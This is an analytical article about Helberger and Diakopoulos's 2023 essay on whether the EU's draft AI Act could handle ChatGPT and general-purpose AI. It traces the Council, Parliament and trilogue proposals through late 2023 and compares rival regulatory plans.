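# "ChatGPT and the AI Act" (2023) by Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos

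## The draft AI Act when ChatGPT appeared

*ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), by Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos, is a six-page essay on whether the AI Act, the European Union's planned law on artificial intelligence, would work for chatbots and other generative AI. The EU had been working on the law since April 2021 and was still negotiating it when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helberger works at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, and Diakopoulos works in communication studies and computer science at Northwestern University in Illinois. The journal *Internet Policy Review* received their essay on 15 February 2023 and published it the next day.

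Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued that the draft classified each AI system by the use its maker intended, which cannot work for a system with no fixed use and millions of users. They argued that such systems do not fit the draft's high-risk class and need their own category, with duties suited to them.

### How an EU law passes

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend it on an equal footing, as the briefing *Artificial intelligence act* notes. Each settles its own version. Negotiators for Parliament, Council and Commission then meet behind closed doors in a trilogue to work out a single text, which must be adopted by both Parliament and Council to become law.

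A later note from the Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), lists the main dates for the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, and the first trilogue meeting followed the same day.

By mid-February 2023, the Council had finished its text but Parliament had not. When Helberger and Diakopoulos write that "the AI Act" allows or requires something under Article 4b or 4c, they are describing the Council's version, since the Commission's proposal had no such articles.

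### Sorting by intended purpose

The European Commission wanted to regulate uses of AI according to how dangerous they are. Its short summary, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the legal text, describes them in more detail.

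The top tier consisted of practices that the draft banned outright, such as social scoring by public authorities or subliminal techniques likely to harm someone. High-risk systems came next, and companies could sell them only after meeting a long list of requirements. Below that, the draft required little more than openness. People had to know when they were talking to a machine, and anyone who used AI to make a deepfake (an image, recording or video that passes for authentic) had to disclose it. The draft imposed no new duties on other AI, though the Commission hoped that its makers would sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

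The draft classed a system as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed outside inspection, such as a medical device, or if its use appeared in Annex III, which listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The Commission could add a use to the list on its own authority if it fell within one of those areas and was at least as risky as the uses already there, but adding a new area would have required changing the law.

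A system's "intended purpose" determines its risk level. The draft defined this as the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. The Commission took the idea from product safety law, where it makes sense because the maker of a lift or a toy can describe what the product is for and test whether it does that safely.

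Software for marking school exams is clearly high-risk under the draft. Its brochure and manual state its purpose, and Annex III covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" (in the Council's 2022 wording). Before the first sale, the company must train the software on data that are relevant, representative and free of errors, and examine those data for bias. It must also test the software against measures fixed in advance and declare the level of accuracy in the instructions. Teachers must be able to override a mark. The company must write technical documentation, check its own compliance (for education the draft required no outside inspector), register the product in an EU database and put the CE mark on it.

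The software's intended purpose affects both whether it is classed as high-risk and what the company must then do. The training data have to suit the setting in which schools will use the software, its accuracy has to be appropriate to the intended purpose, and testing need not go beyond what that purpose requires. Without an intended purpose, it is unclear what the company should test for or how accurate the software must be.

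The same language model could power two tools that fall into different risk classes, because the adopted law, like the draft, classifies systems by their intended use. In its guidance on the law, the European Commission treats a tool that proposes grades for exams counting towards a final evaluation as high-risk. A tool that checks a teacher's exam paper for grammar and ambiguous questions can fall outside that class.

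### Provider, professional user, end user

The company in this example is the provider, meaning it develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The school is the "user" in the drafts, the "professional user" in Helberger and Diakopoulos's paper, and the "deployer" in the final law. The school's duties are lighter than the provider's. It must follow the instructions, monitor how the software performs, keep the logs it controls, and stop using the software and alert the provider if something goes seriously wrong.

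A user could become a provider under the Commission's proposal. If the school used its marking software to screen job applicants, it would be changing the intended purpose of a high-risk system. Article 28 would then transfer the provider's duties from the original company to the school. That rule covered only systems that were already high-risk. An organisation that put an ordinary system to a use listed as high-risk might also count as a provider, though less obviously, because it would be putting a high-risk system into service under its own name.

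The draft Act barely covered end users, meaning private individuals using AI at home. The Commission's definition of "user" excluded private use. The Council's text included private individuals but exempted them from almost all duties, apart from the transparency rules. However, it let anyone who suspected a breach of the law complain to the national authority.

If ChatGPT replaces the marking software, OpenAI is the provider, a school whose teachers use it to mark essays is the professional user, and a pupil who asks it for help with homework is an end user. The paper's objections start from the fact that the school decides to use ChatGPT in the way the Annex III entry describes, and OpenAI may never hear of it.

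The difficulty predates ChatGPT. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, point out that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model that also had no intended purpose, came out in June 2020, ten months before the Commission's proposal. In their view, the Commission had carried over the approach of its February 2020 White Paper, which reflected the debates of earlier years. People then worried about software with a definable purpose, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

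### What the Council added

Boine and Rolnick also write that European policymakers noticed the gap and decided to add rules on general-purpose AI after ChatGPT's release. This is wrong about the Council. A compromise draft from November 2021 (Council of the EU, 2021) already had a separate Article 52a on general-purpose AI systems. The member states' ambassadors approved the final wording of the Council's position on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT came out. The claim fits Parliament better, since its rules on "foundation models" date from 2023.

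That final wording comes from the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It defines a general-purpose AI system as one that the provider intends "to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or speech, generating audio or video, answering questions or translating, and that others may use in many contexts and build into many other systems. The definition is wide enough to cover a plain speech-recognition engine as well as ChatGPT. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group that campaigns on automated systems, joined a group of AI experts in calling it a good model because of this breadth, as they did not want rules that covered only chatbots.

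Under Article 4b, general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems, or as components of them, would have to meet the high-risk requirements. These would apply only after the Commission adopted an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that the law empowers it to issue, adapting them to the characteristics of general-purpose systems and to what is technically feasible. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law entered into force to adopt the act. The Council liked this route partly because it would give the member states the final say over the details. The provider would check its own compliance, keep the technical documentation available for ten years, and give companies that build high-risk products on its system the information they need to comply, with protection for trade secrets.

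The drafters had seen the problem with intended purpose and tried to address it in Article 4b(6), which told providers of general-purpose AI to read "intended purpose" in the high-risk rules as "possible use" as a high-risk system. Helberger and Diakopoulos worry that "may be used" could mean the duties start only once somebody does use the system in a high-risk area. Article 4b(6), which they do not mention, counts against that reading. But it does not solve the problem of testing. Testing a chatbot for every possible high-risk use is an open-ended task, unlike testing marking software for marking, and the draft left how much of it a provider would really have to do to an implementing act not yet written.

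Under Article 4c, Article 4b would not apply to a provider that had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or other information supplied with the system. The essay presents this as an opt-out but does not mention the two remaining paragraphs of Article 4c. Under those paragraphs, the provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that detected misuse, or heard of it, had to take all necessary and proportionate measures to prevent more of it, depending on how widespread and serious it was.

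Under the draft's wording, a disclaimer alone would not have been enough to exempt OpenAI. People were publicly using ChatGPT to grade essays and judge CVs within weeks, so OpenAI would have had trouble claiming in good faith that it had no reason to expect such uses. In practice, much would have depended on who checked the provider's good faith, and when. Article 4c sets up no procedure for such a check, and a provider that decided it was exempt would have had little reason to request one.

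### Parliament's suggestion of February 2023

Parliament was still drafting, led by co-rapporteurs Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania. On 6 February 2023 they circulated a new compromise version of Annex III. PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act*, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that this version added a category for generative systems like ChatGPT, under which AI-generated text would count as high-risk if readers could mistake it for human writing. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Artificial intelligence* also reports a rapporteurs' proposal on systems that generate complex texts. According to Helberger and Diakopoulos, the suggestion extended to deepfakes showing people saying or doing things they never said or did.

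"ChatGPT and the AI Act" attributes the proposal to "the European Parliament", but it was a working draft by two negotiators that Parliament had not adopted. The European Conservative reported that other members, mostly from the centre-right, criticised the idea.

It would also have been an odd entry in Annex III, where most entries name a setting and a decision, such as a university admitting students, an employer filtering applications or a bank scoring a borrower. This one covered a kind of output, however it was used. A chatbot's summary of a football match would have been high-risk if it read well enough. Deepfakes, for which the Commission had thought a label sufficient, would have become high-risk too.

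### The Digital Services Act

Helberger and Diakopoulos looked to another EU law as a model, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which regulates online platforms. They write that Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to monitor their algorithmic systems regularly for "systemic risks", meaning actual and foreseeable harm to fundamental rights and society, including harm from building generative AI into their services. The duty applies because of a service's size, lasts as long as the service runs, and does not depend on a predefined list of dangerous uses. The closest equivalent in the draft AI Act was post-market monitoring, under which providers of high-risk systems had to collect experience from their use and correct the product where necessary. Article 4b would have extended this duty to general-purpose AI once the implementing act was in place, but the duty concerned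 faults in a product, whereas the DSA covers a service's effects on society.

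## The essay's three arguments and proposals

Helberger and Diakopoulos say that two features, "dynamic context" and scale of use, set generative AI apart from the software the Commission had in mind. Dynamic context means that the provider does not build the system for any particular setting or conditions of use. The scale comes from ease of use. A chatbot takes ordinary language and returns text, sound or pictures that most people can judge for themselves, so nobody needs training to use it. ChatGPT had 100 million active users in the first months after its launch. They also link the range of uses to the amount of training data, which they put at 300 billion words for ChatGPT.

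The arguments about classification and contracts depend mostly on dynamic context. A chatbot with fifty users would be just as hard to classify by intended purpose as ChatGPT, while marking software would be easy to classify even if every school in Europe bought it. Scale matters more for the argument about unforeseen risks, because a fault that spoils one conversation in a million occurs every day at ChatGPT's size.

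### The general-risk category

The draft Act bases a system's risk class on the purpose its provider states, but with general-purpose AI, the professional user determines the risk class by deciding what to do with the system. Helberger and Diakopoulos consider and reject two legal responses. The first is to apply the high-risk duties only once somebody puts the system to a high-risk use. By then the provider has trained and released the model, and any bias, privacy violation or unlawfully used material in it has spread to many applications. The second is to treat every such system as high-risk, since nobody can rule out a high-risk use. They see a serious danger of over-regulation in this, because it would impose the full set of duties on a tool that many people use for film reviews and poems.

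Helberger and Diakopoulos propose making general-purpose AI a "general-risk category" of its own, with duties that fit its characteristics. The draft AI Act offered a precedent because it already dealt with chatbots and deepfakes separately, through transparency rules.

The argument also depends on a premise they mostly leave unstated, that only the provider, not those further down the line, can repair flaws in the data and the model. Recruitment, one of the areas in Annex III, shows why this is plausible. Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot to rank 200 applications for an engineering job, although the provider's instructions exclude all high-risk uses. The model has learned from its training text to associate engineering with men, so it ranks women slightly lower.

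If the exclusion is valid, the provider does not have to meet the high-risk requirements or give other companies the information they would need to meet them. The employer might count as the provider of a high-risk system, because it has used an ordinary tool for a purpose listed as high-risk. It would then have to check the training data for bias, although it has never seen that data. If the employer is only a user, its duties are, in the essay's words, "entirely unclear". Under the Council's text, the women who applied could complain to the national authority, but they would first have to find out that a chatbot had ranked them.

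Helberger and Diakopoulos conclude that providers' incentives under the draft to think about safety from the start were "potentially close to zero". This goes too far as an account of the Council's text, because OpenAI could hardly have relied on its exclusion under the conditions in Article 4c when uses like the recruiter's were already well known. Other laws also gave OpenAI reasons to take care. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, told a committee of the German parliament in May 2023 that data protection, non-discrimination and product liability law apply to model developers in any case (Hacker 2023, *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*).

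A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. A provider that discovered misuse had to prevent further misuse, which it could do by blocking requests that contain CVs. Article 4c gave it no reason to examine the training data, which Helberger and Diakopoulos care about most. The exemption also depended partly on what the provider knew, so a provider that wanted to keep the exemption had some reason not to look for misuse.

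Helberger and Diakopoulos give very little detail on the category itself. They do not say whether providers would have to test their systems, document them, register them or pay fines. It is also unclear whether the category would cover a plain speech-recognition engine, as the Council's definition did, or whether the recruiter's employer would still take on high-risk duties when it used a general-risk system for a listed purpose. Heavy duties would bring back the over-regulation they wanted to avoid, while light ones might change little for the women in the example. They answer that the duties should suit the technology, but this is hard to assess without knowing what the duties are.

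Helberger and Diakopoulos go further in only one area, training data. The draft's data rules dealt mainly with completeness, accuracy and bias. They add what they call "extraction fairness", meaning the legal and moral concerns about exploiting people's work on a large scale without their knowledge, permission, credit or payment. A data set could meet the draft's rules and still contain a novelist's entire output without the novelist's knowledge.

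The fairness of extracting training data may be the best reason for a separate category, though the essay does not emphasize it. The provider takes novels during training, before anyone has used the system, so no list of dangerous uses could cover the problem.

It is less clear what the provider should do about it. Disclosure would address the novelist's lack of knowledge, but permission, credit and payment each call for a different remedy, and Helberger and Diakopoulos do not choose among them. One could object that copyright law should handle this, and that checking everything would be prohibitively expensive. Hacker warns against requiring a developer who has processed 20 million images to work out which are protected. He would let developers disclose too much rather than too little, and let each author decide whether to act.

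### Monitoring for risks nobody has listed

Helberger and Diakopoulos write that it is "simply impossible to predict" what risks will come from releasing extremely powerful models to so many people for so many purposes. They are partly responding to a suggestion from Parliament's negotiators, which treated AI text that passes for human writing as the main danger. Helberger and Diakopoulos name several others: loss of privacy, harm to creativity, factual mistakes, too much trust in ChatGPT's legal expertise, output that people cannot verify, disinformation on a larger scale, cybersecurity problems, and regulators with more cases than they can handle. Many of these have little to do with whether people mistake AI text for human writing. For example, bad legal advice from ChatGPT can harm a tenant who follows it, even if the tenant knows that a machine wrote it.

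This long list of harms conflicts with the essay's claim that prediction is impossible. A more defensible claim is that in early 2023 people could name kinds of harm but could not say which would turn out to be common or serious, or where they would occur. That is enough to support the essay's conclusion, because Annex III depended on this information and was hard to extend.

Helberger and Diakopoulos suggest that providers of "very large generative AI models" should regularly monitor for systemic risks and reduce them, instead of extending the annex. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA already require this of the largest platforms. They call the proposal "conceivable" and do not set a threshold for "very large". The DSA measures a platform's size by its number of users, but a "very large" model could be one with many users or one that took a lot of computing power to train, and many models could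 meet only one of these criteria. Under either definition, the duty would apply to fewer companies than the general-risk category, which would include general-purpose AI of every size.

A provider cannot watch for a harm that nobody has thought of, and Article 34 does not solve this problem because it covers only actual and foreseeable effects. Regular monitoring does catch harm that has already begun, which a fixed list cannot do. But a chatbot provider sees less than a platform does. A social network can follow a false story as it spreads, while OpenAI usually sees only the conversation in which somebody wrote it.

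Helberger and Diakopoulos recommended the DSA as a model in 2023, but a year later they found serious gaps in it. In *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (2024), written with Kimon Kieslich, they criticise both the DSA and the AI Act for covering only "known" and "reasonably foreseeable" risks. They also object that both laws leave most of the assessment to the companies, which may concentrate on the risks that are least inconvenient for their business.

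In *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) propose SSE, a method in which many different people write short stories about the future of a technology. They present it as a complement to existing systemic risk assessments and provide a guidebook for scientists and policymakers.

The researchers first recruit a mixed group, which can include developers, organisations that use the technology, and private users, including people from marginalised groups. They explain what the technology can and cannot do, where it seems to be heading, and what makes a good story. Each participant then writes a story alone, in a survey or at a workshop. A poster by Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger gives the length as at least 300 words. Participants also answer questions about their stories, such as which of their values are at stake, what might prevent the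 harm, or whether a proposed law would help. The researchers then sort the effects they find in the stories into themes and count them. With enough stories, they can also compare groups, for example to see whether developers and private users have different worries.

The team developed the method over three earlier studies. The one on news, *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), asked for plausible stories and did not try to predict events, which the researchers thought was impossible. Another dealt with personal chatbots. In the study on the effects of regulation, the language model GPT-4 wrote pairs of stories, one with and one without the AI Act's transparency rule for AI-generated content. Then 234 people rated the stories for severity, plausibility, magnitude and the effect on vulnerable groups. Their ratings suggest that people expect the rule to reduce at least some of the harm. This is weak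 evidence about what the rule would do, since the participants were judging fiction.

The poster quotes from a story about a man called Robert, who gives readers superficial AI output and realises that most of them cannot tell it from well-researched work. "He felt defeated," the participant writes. The story suggests how the harm might develop and affect the people who produce the news. But Parliament's negotiators were already worried about readers mistaking AI text for human writing in February 2023, so this harm is not one of the "unknown unknowns" that the authors hope to find.

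Kieslich and colleagues discuss several objections to their own method. They doubt that businesses will adopt it unless policymakers require it, because it does not produce the standard metrics that companies and standards bodies prefer. It can also be expensive, since participants need paying and somebody has to analyse all the stories, but they reply that protecting people from harm need not be cheap. Some marginalised groups may be unable or unwilling to take part, so Kieslich and colleagues recommend building trust and involving researchers from different cultural backgrounds. Finally, the stories depend on the instructions, so a briefing that is mostly about disinformation will produce stories about disinformation.

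The method still partly answers the objection. Once fifty people have described a harm in writing, a provider will find it harder to argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, so a duty limited to foreseeable risks may cover it. The provider would still have to decide which of several hundred stories to act on, and the method does not estimate how likely any of them is. Fröhling and colleagues (2026) instead use simulated agents for systemic risks, because human foresight weakens over longer periods.

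### Who writes the rules of use

Somebody has to decide what people may do with a system that has no fixed purpose, and Helberger and Diakopoulos observe that providers were already doing this in their contracts. OpenAI listed "greater risk" uses, including healthcare, therapy, wellness, coaching, finance and news, and imposed extra obligations on anyone who used its models for them. Some of these uses were not on the draft AI Act's high-risk list. The terms for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, prohibited much more than the draft did. Users could not use it to generate false information to harm others, to defame or harass people, or to give medical advice or interpret medical results.

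Helberger and Diakopoulos use the term private ordering for providers setting the rules of use through contract terms. They think such terms are useful and help people work out what responsible use looks like. But they are concerned because the provider writes the terms, knows far more about the system than the customer, and has a legal incentive to push liability onto the weaker party. Article 4c would have strengthened that incentive by rewarding providers for excluding uses. If every provider has its own list of excluded uses, the law also loses some of the certainty and uniformity it was supposed to bring. They therefore want regulators to be able to check whether contract terms and instructions are fair, adequate and of good quality.

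Helberger and Diakopoulos say that the draft AI Act set no requirements for the fairness and quality of instructions. This is not quite right about quality, since providers of high-risk systems had to declare the systems' level of accuracy in the instructions. The claim is fairer for general-purpose AI excluded under Article 4c, to which the high-risk requirements would not have applied.

The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms protects only consumers, so it would not help a school or an employer that accepts OpenAI's standard terms. Nor would it help the women whose CVs the recruiter ranked, because they have no contract with the provider. The essay's own proposal could also fail to protect them. A regulator who asked only whether the terms were fair between OpenAI and the employer might approve a contract that left the applicants with nobody to hold responsible. Helberger and Diakopoulos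 say that contracts matter for risks to society, which suggests a broader check, but they do not describe how it would work.

The think tank Open Future took a more favourable view of private ordering. Its short comment *Helberger and Diakopoulos on the AI Act and ChatGPT* (March 2023) suggested considering how regulation could work together with Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which allow people to use and adapt a model but forbid certain uses. The Stable Diffusion terms that Helberger and Diakopoulos cite come from such a licence.

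This has some merit for openly released models. OpenAI can close the account of a customer who breaks its rules, but a developer who has let people download a model cannot do this, so a licence is one of the few means of control left. It is a weak one, because the developer would have to find out about the misuse and then go to court. Open Future does not discuss enforcement, or the unequal bargaining power that worries Helberger and Diakopoulos.

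### The alternative of regulating uses

Eleven days before the essay appeared, Hacker, Engel and Mauer published a different plan in *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models*. They argue that the AI Act should regulate specific high-risk applications, such as scoring résumés, rather than the pre-trained model itself, with some exceptions. Under their plan, whoever deploys and uses a model for such an application would carry the high-risk duties, including risk management and transparency. For résumé scoring, that would be the employer or a company that sells it a screening tool built on the model.

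Their main reason is that nobody could comply with the Council's version. Because Article 4b(6) replaced "intended purpose" with "possible use", a provider would have had to analyse the risks to health, safety and every fundamental right in each conceivable high-risk use. Hacker calls this nearly impossible and largely a waste of money, since many of these uses will never exist. Only large companies could afford to try, which would hurt small developers and open-source projects. He compares models to screws, which have to meet strict standards if they go into a spaceship but not if they are sold in a DIY shop.

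The comparison is less convincing for bias, because a recruiter and a person writing a poem may well be using the same model, whereas a DIY shop's screws do not end up in spaceships. Hacker and colleagues accept part of this point. They would make developers follow non-discrimination rules and a version of the draft's data requirements, because dealing with bias is most effective where the data come in. By May 2023 Hacker was describing three layers of duties: minimum standards for all models, high-risk rules for high-risk uses, and rules on cooperation between the companies involved. The minimum standards, in effect a general-risk category with specific duties, included transparency, selected data duties, cybersecurity, sustainability and content moderation.

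Open Future saw a similarity between the essay's proposal and an earlier Verfassungsblog post by Hacker, Andreas Engel and Theresa List, *Understanding and Regulating ChatGPT, and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023). Hacker, Engel and Mauer, like the essay, draw on the DSA, but mainly on its content moderation rules. The DSA deals with services that host other people's content, so a standalone chatbot, which produces its own, falls outside it. Under their plan, users could report harmful output. Registered "trusted flaggers", such as NGOs or volunteer programmers, would try out prompts and send the developer those that produced hate speech or other problematic content. The developer would have to respond, dealing with the flaggers' reports first, and change the system or block the output. This too would help with unforeseen harm, since outsiders would keep looking for it after release.

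Like Hacker and colleagues, Helberger and Diakopoulos oppose classifying every general-purpose system as high-risk, want developers to deal with problems in the training data, and recognise that professional users depend on information from the provider. Helberger and Diakopoulos would have regulators check the contracts that govern cooperation between providers and these users. Hacker and colleagues would create legal rights to information, with protection for trade secrets, drawing on how American courts make the parties to a lawsuit disclose evidence before trial.

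The essay and Hacker differ on whether the provider should have to look for risks to society as a whole. The German committee asked Hacker whether generative AI needed a systemic risk analysis like the DSA's. He agreed that somebody should do one, but thought developers were badly placed for it and suggested an AI office, national regulators or specialised NGOs. Elsewhere in the same testimony, he proposed that developers of large enough systems set up a fuller compliance system modelled on Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which cover assessing and reducing systemic risk. He did not explain how the two proposals fit together. Since the second comes in a passage on hate speech and fake news, he probably meant a duty limited to harmful content.

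Hacker's division of labour works well for the recruiter. The employer can test the ranking for its own vacancy, for instance by swapping men's and women's names on the same CVs, but the provider cannot do that for every vacancy in Europe. Only the provider can change the training data. The general-risk category does not rule out this arrangement.

The tenant who got bad legal advice is a harder case because the tenant used the chatbot directly, not through an employer, school or bank, so there is no professional user to carry the high-risk duties. The tenant could report the answer, but only after noticing that it was wrong. Under Hacker's plan, regulators and NGOs would have to find out how often this happens, but they don't have the conversations. The provider often does, which is a good reason to require it to check them for such errors.

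## The 2023 negotiations and the essay's part in them

Helberger and Diakopoulos published their essay almost ten months before the negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The European Parliament's research service summarised it for members, and both authors later joined a workshop that produced recommendations for the negotiators. Several of the agreed rules resemble the essay's proposals, but there is no record that the essay changed the wording of the law.

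### The essay's readers

At the end of March, the research service issued a short briefing for members of Parliament, *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023). It described two of the essay's three proposals, the separate risk category and the monitoring modelled on the DSA, but left out the checks on contract terms. It also described the monitoring as applying to all general-purpose systems, whereas the essay had suggested it only for providers of "very large" models.

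The briefing gave the same space to rival plans, including Hacker, Engel and Mauer's. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop wanted rules that accounted for open-source releases and the many companies that may be involved between a model's developer and its users. Engler and Renda wanted to discourage the use of general-purpose models in high-risk systems through an API, which lets one company's software use another's model. Otherwise, they preferred soft commitments, such as a voluntary code of practice. Madiega did not recommend any of the plans. Members could have read about the idea of a separate category in the briefing, but that does not show whether any of them did, or what they thought of it.

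In May, Lennett (2023) quoted the essay in the Tech Policy Press article *Can Europe's Laws Keep Up with AI's New Arms Race?* to explain why ChatGPT might have exposed a flaw in the draft. Lennett used the essay's points about context and scale, but none of its remedies. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) also cite the essay in an academic paper, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, listing it with Hacker and colleagues' paper as part of the debate on whether general-purpose AI needed its own laws.

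### Parliament's duties for foundation models

In its position of 14 June 2023, Parliament proposed legal text on the questions in that debate. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis from the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, describes the main duties in that text. Providers of foundation models would have to identify and reduce foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts, and document any risks they could not remove. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated, design their models not to produce illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training.

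These duties would have applied to the model regardless of its use, which is close to the essay's first proposal. If a recruiter ranked job applicants with a chatbot, the developer of the underlying model would have had to check it for bias, even if the instructions excluded recruitment. The summaries of copyrighted data would have addressed one part of extraction fairness, creators' lack of knowledge about the use of their work. Parliament had also dropped the February suggestion to list human-sounding AI text as high-risk, which the essay criticised. But it put the new duties under the title on high-risk systems, which caused inconsistencies, and it did not include an extra tier for the largest models.

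Others had publicly asked for much the same thing. In April 2023, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) argued in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* that some harms come with the model and follow it into every application, including hate speech and the reproduction of phone numbers and medical documents from the training data. Companies that use the model usually cannot inspect that data, so the original developer has to deal with these harms. The AI Now Institute, whose staff helped lead the work, counted more than 50 individual and institutional signatories. Matthias Spielkamp and Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch signed, but Helberger and Diakopoulos did not.

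Gebru and colleagues also made a better case against Article 4c, the Council's exemption for providers that exclude high-risk uses. Unlike the essay, they quoted the condition that a provider must have no sufficient reason to expect misuse. They still thought the exemption misguided, because a developer's choices about data and design create risks whether or not it can foresee a particular use. They compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which usually fail to tell people how companies use their data.

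Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, explained the reasoning behind Parliament's rules. Gstrein and colleagues report him as saying that Parliament wanted to cover the whole chain of companies so that developers would deal with problems such as language bias early on, regardless of the final application. This reasoning fits the essay, the April brief, and Hacker's minimum standards for all models equally well.

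### The Amsterdam workshop

Helberger and Diakopoulos took a more direct part in July 2023, when AlgorithmWatch and the University of Amsterdam's AI, Media and Democracy Lab held a workshop for academics and civil society groups. AlgorithmWatch published the resulting recommendations, *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), in September, during the trilogue. The document lists both Helberger and Diakopoulos among 21 participants and gives Helberger as the lab's contact. According to a footnote, participants did not necessarily endorse every recommendation.

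| Subject | What the group asked for | Relation to the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Definitions that do not depend on the provider's intention; clearer roles for providers, deployers and affected people; a strict test for "open source" | Follows from the essay's objection to intended purpose; the open-source test is new |
| Contracts | Regulatory checks on terms and instructions; deletion of Article 4c; a duty on companies to help each other comply | Continues the essay, partly in the same words |
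| Extractive practices | Duties to assess and reduce discrimination, environmental damage, mistreatment of workers, and breaches of copyright and data protection | Continues extraction fairness and widens it |
| Division of responsibility | A general principle of shared responsibility, from developer to deployer | Develops the essay's remarks on cooperation |
| Rights of affected people | Rights to an explanation, to consult a human, to object and to a remedy, against any company in the chain | New |
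| Impact assessment | Continuous assessment by providers and deployers, similar to Article 34 of the DSA; independent audits; data access for researchers | Continues the essay, without its limit to very large models |
| Standards and research | An assessment method set by the Commission instead of by technical standards; room for researchers to test systems after release | New |
| Other laws | Clearer or stronger rules in platform, competition, data protection, labour and environmental law | Mostly new |

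The clearest borrowing is the call, in both texts, for regulatory scrutiny of the "fairness, quality and adequacy" of contractual terms and instructions. Parliament's June text already had a narrower rule, Article 28a, against unfair terms that a company imposes on a small business or start-up in contracts for parts of high-risk systems. The group wanted to extend this rule to general-purpose AI.

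The new rights would have filled the gap that the essay's checks on contracts left for job applicants. An applicant whom a chatbot had ranked too low could have demanded an explanation and pursued either the employer or OpenAI. If she had shown plausible harm, the company would have had to prove that it did all it reasonably could to prevent that harm.

On training data, the group asked for an easy, machine-readable way for creators to opt out, rights of access, and a reversed burden of proof. It did not ask for payment, which the essay had included in extraction fairness. On 15 September, AlgorithmWatch issued a correction that removed a separate recommendation on copyright law.

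The general-risk category, the essay's best-known proposal, is missing too. Parliament had probably made it less urgent in June by writing separate duties for foundation models, so the group could argue about what those duties should be. The group asked companies to monitor for "reasonably foreseeable" effects, a limit that Helberger and Diakopoulos criticised in the finished law a year later.

### General-purpose systems used at scale

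Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, had to combine Parliament's rules for models with the Council's rules for systems. By October, according to Gulf News, negotiators favoured an approach like the DSA's, with the strictest rules for the largest companies. The Council note of 17 October contains Spain's first detailed outline.

Providers of all foundation models would have to document and evaluate them and give other companies the information needed to build on them. Providers of "very capable" models would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks and have approved outside experts attack the models to find weaknesses (red-teaming). Spain proposed to identify these models mainly by the amount of computation used in training.

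A further tier covered general-purpose AI systems "used at scale", because wide adoption may itself bring higher risks. A system would qualify if it had 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Both figures were in square brackets, which meant they were still open to negotiation. The second is the DSA's threshold for a very large platform. Providers of these systems would have the same red-teaming and risk assessment duties as providers of very capable models. A provider above the threshold could ask for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the risks of wide adoption. The duties could also apply to a smaller system if measures at the model level could not adequately address its risks.

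This tier came closer to the essay's second proposal than anything else in the negotiations, and it supplied the threshold the essay had not specified. It is hard to say whether ChatGPT would have passed the end-user test, because the widely quoted figure of 100 million users was worldwide and the tier concerned use in the EU.

Google asked for the whole tier to be rejected. Its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) argues that the number of users is a poor measure of risk. A system with few users can do great damage if those users make decisions in critical sectors, and millions of people may use a system for trivial tasks. Malicious users will look for a tool that suits them, whether or not it is popular. Google added that user numbers change, that providers know them only after release, and that it is unclear how to count the users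 of a model that many other companies have built into their products. It also complained that the tier overlapped with the one for very capable models.

The point about critical sectors is correct, but it counts only against using user numbers as the sole test, which Spain had not proposed. Google conceded that known risks may become more likely to cause harm as more people use a system, and that is much of the case for the tier. User numbers are known only after release, but this matters little if the duty is to keep monitoring a system already in use. Counting users was difficult, and Spain admitted that it still needed a method for systems that developers obtain through a software library. Instead of counting users, Google wanted to test what models can do and leave the details to voluntary codes. Such tests could find a dangerous ability before release, but they would not show how people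 come to rely on a chatbot.

### Deadlock and agreement

In November the dispute moved from thresholds to whether there should be binding rules for foundation models at all. The Next Web (2023) reported that France, Germany and Italy opposed such rules because they feared the rules would harm innovation and their own companies. These companies included Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

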